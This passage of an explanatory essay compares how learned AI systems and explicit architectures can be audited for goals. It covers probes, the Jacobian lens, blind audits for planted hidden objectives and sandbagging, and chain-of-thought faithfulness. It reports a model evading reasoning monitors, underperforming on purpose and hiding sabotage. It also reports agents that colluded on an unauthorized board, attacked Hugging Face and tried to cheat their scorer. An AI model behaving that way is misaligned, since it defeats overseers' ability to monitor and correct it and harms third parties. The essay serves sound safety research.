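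Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games, using the agent's later behavior as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes that read the network's activity did far better than probes that saw only the board. The network had therefore computed something that the probes, which are simple formulas, couldn't get directly from the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate during the wait.

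A probe might still pick up information that the agent never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues changed the activity and watched what the agent did. If g stands for the numbers at a square and w for the probe's weights for an answer, the change is:

- new g = g + w

Suppose, for simplicity, that a square had only two numbers, 1 and 0.5. If the weights for "left" are (1, 0) and the weights for "never" are (0, 1), the totals are 1 and 0.5, and the probe predicts "left". Adding the weights for "never" changes the numbers to 1 and 1.5, so the prediction becomes "never". If the agent relies on the same information, it should change its plan too.

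Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
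|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the network. The probes' weights still did much better than the random ones in most of the comparisons, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes find. The levels are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made 25 of each type and rotated or mirrored them to get 200.

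The probes reveal a plan, though, but not the goal behind it. A person who sees arrows running from boxes to targets can guess that the agent's goal is to move the boxes there. In AERA's robot arm, nobody had to guess because the goal was an entry at the top of the chain. Bush and colleagues also had to decide in advance what to look for, which they could do because they knew the game. A probe for the direction of pushes would not reveal a goal unrelated to boxes. A developer can list the goals in a NARS memory without knowing in advance what to look for.

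To keep the plan changed, the researchers had to add "never" to the short route again at every step, and the change applied only to particular squares of a particular level. In MicroPsi, a developer can change the weight of a need once and expect the new weight to stay. The Sokoban network is also small. Its three layers hold 6,144 numbers in total, arranged in the same layout as the board. A language model is far larger and has no board layout to guide inspection.

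### Words inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that doesn't require someone to guess the right concept first. A language model works through its input in layers and produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The researchers ask, for the activity at a middle layer, which tokens it tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly:

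- J = the average effect of a small change at this layer on the activity at the last layer
- scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activity being examined, and W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for every token. The other two operations put the numbers on a standard scale. The average covers a thousand varied prompts, so it reflects what the activity usually leads to rather than its effect in any one text. The result is a ranked list of words.

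Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

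The labels therefore have a better basis than the names of nodes in many symbolic programs. "Spider" is the word this activity tends to produce, not a name a programmer chose, and replacing the activity had the effect the word would suggest.

A word that the lens shows may also have no effect on the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases, but only naming the author depended on it. Similarly, the household robot's goal of clean floors was readable but played no part in its vacuuming.

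The lens also captures only part of the model's activity. The activity it can translate into words accounts for at most 10% of the total variation. This figure doesn't measure influence on behavior, but other tests suggest that much of that influence also lies outside what the lens captures. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest words at each position, the model's accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell, almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. Its scores on judging whether a text was positive or negative and on answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. In another task, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which required keeping track of the number of characters, but no character count appeared in the lens.

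Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results using global workspace theory, which LIDA is also based on. They argue that training has produced something like a global workspace in language models, though without LIDA's separate processes competing for entry.

The results most relevant to an inspector looking for goals come from models with known faults. In a model trained by its developers to exploit biases in the scoring of its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words would give an inspector good reason to look further. But the inspector couldn't tell from the words alone whether the model wanted a reward or was only thinking about one, and a model checking someone else's code for tricks might produce the same list. NARS keeps this distinction by storing "the soil is moist" as a belief in one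 table and as a desire in another.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to correct a model by training it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Suppressing those words largely undid the improvement. Although the researchers still had to make the change by training, this comes closer to an edit than ordinary retraining does, because they could point to the part of the activity that carried the change.

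Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying the company's own models. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't test the larger results.

### Predicting behavior from internal activity

An inspector usually wants to know what a system will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read internal activity help predict this. They gave a language model the record of another model's conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate whether the edit would change a certain behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

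Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools:

- activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activity
- natural-language autoencoders, which describe the activity in sentences
- sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into features that each have a short description.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models the researchers examined. Using another company's model as the predictor made no difference, and neither did automatically adjusting the prompts and settings overnight.

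The paper's explanation is that the tools' output nearly always described both what the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did affect the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a causal connection in only 0.6% of cases. A reasoning trace in AERA or NARS consists largely of such connections, even if some of the beliefs behind them are wrong.

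Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the Jacobian lens, and they allowed the tools only to read activity, not to change it. This rule excluded the swaps and added weights that gave the strongest results in the other two studies. They had a good reason for it, since a predictor that could change the prompt could just run the experiment. A developer with full access can also run the experiment, and often should.

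### Audits for hidden objectives

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an early example from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways that the developers didn't intend, and it was trained to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. In a different exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only talk to the models couldn't identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

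Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an investigator program that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and can repeat an audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of a language model by training it on either example conversations or documents that described the behavior. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

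| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model write the user's side of many chats | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a helper that supplies the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and a change to the model's activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

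The three best tools work from outside the network. One of the behaviors was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this by talking to the model, and none of the tools that read or changed internal activity helped. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The investigator used this clue to identify the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

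Tools that work on internal activity helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made the results slightly worse with the stronger training. The investigator did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, succeeding in only 22.2% of runs across all the tools.

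A company auditing its own new model wouldn't know which of these cases the model resembled. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. On the other hand, a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in audits of models with planted biases, success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily each model put its bias into words. Success on models that readily describe their biases may therefore be weak evidence that an audit would work on one that doesn't.

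If the designers of an OpenCog agent had stored one of these behaviors as a goal, a reviewer could find it by listing the goal atoms, which is an advantage over a 22% success rate. But the list wouldn't show a preference the agent had learned through its attention links, and nobody has measured how often a reviewer would notice one.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can be much easier to read than a list of NARS inferences. But the NARS list records operations that the program carried out, while a chain of thought is text that the network generates, and it may leave out things that influenced the network.

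To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that suggests one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, the chain of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

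Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the share of those runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgment rate better than size did. The models mentioned the hint more often in their reasoning (about 87.5%, by a count of keywords) than in their final answers (about 28.6%), so a user who sees only the answer misses much of what a developer could read in the reasoning.

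These rates depend partly on how cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also an artificial test, though *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on standard questions with no hints. For example, a model might give the same answer to two opposite questions and produce a different argument each time.

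Written reasoning can still be useful to an inspector if it leaves things out, because someone watching for sabotage needs only enough to notice that something is wrong. Developers call this monitorability, and it can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

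OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide, and it considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from monitors having less to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

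Astra's design may make this more pressing in later models. Astra uses a looped network, which passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before producing any text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

Written reasoning may deserve more trust on hard problems. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing a model's internal words harmed its mathematics much less when it wrote out the steps. The written steps seemed to replace work the model would otherwise have had to do internally. OpenAI similarly suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model can leave out its reasons when it can do the task without writing anything down.

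### Inferring motives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

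The agents were supposed to work separately. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the Italian firm noze, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. No prompt had told them to attack anyone, and the investigators had no goal store to inspect, so they had to infer the motive from the agents' messages, reasoning and actions. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in his summary that the agents had found a way to cheat and were trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

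The agents' written reasoning was valuable to the investigators, one of whom writes in a post archived by The Code that they got a fairly good overall picture of whether the agents knew their actions were unwanted, how they thought about deception, and why they helped one another. A single agent's reasoning can be misleading, but the investigators could compare accounts of the same events from hundreds of agents. The agents also differed in how they responded. A passage quoted on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation* describes one that judged another agent's activity to be malicious and did not take part.

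The same record had serious weaknesses. Reading 70,000 messages for ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, so the investigators used AI systems to help. They trusted those systems because they had no strong reason to think the systems would undermine the work. The noze summary also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Having a separate program write the log where the agent can't reach it would prevent spoofing in both explicit and learned systems.

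People can also accept the investigators' account and still disagree about what the agents ultimately wanted. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler reading, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scoring helped them do so. On that reading, understanding the scoring program was a means to completing the task. Training could instead have taught the agents to seek this understanding for its own sake, in which case they might also seek it on tasks where it was no help.

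The messages alone may not settle this. Researchers could rerun the evaluation in a closed simulation, give some agents a full description of the scoring program at the start, and see whether they still tried to interfere with it. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to check whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. With NARS, an investigator could start by looking up the derived goal and the serial numbers of the evidence behind it. She would face a similar question about whether the goal had become alienated from its parent, but she wouldn't have to infer that the goal existed.

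### One audit for both kinds of system

None of these studies applies the same audit to an explicit architecture and a learned system. Bush and colleagues examined game-playing networks, and the others examined language models. The tests of NARS, MicroPsi and AERA described earlier measured performance or demonstrated a trace, and none of them had blind investigators look for a planted fault.

A joint audit would need systems of similar ability, and so would a fair comparison of traces. If reviewers found 90% of the faults in a robot that waters tomatoes and 40% of those in a language model, much of the gap could arise because the language model has more to search.

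Sokoban would be a fairer first test. Bush and colleagues' agent already plays it well, and researchers could write a planner with the explicit goal of getting every box onto a target. They could then give both systems the same hidden preference, such as always filling the leftmost target first, and ask reviewers to find it.

The result would depend heavily on where the researchers hid the preference in the planning program. A reviewer would find it in a minute if it were a labeled goal, but could miss it if it were expressed only in the order in which the program lists the targets, for the same reason that students learned so little from the order of MYCIN's rules. The researchers would need to test both versions, and to train the preference into the network in more than one way, because the training method made such a large difference in the audits of language models.
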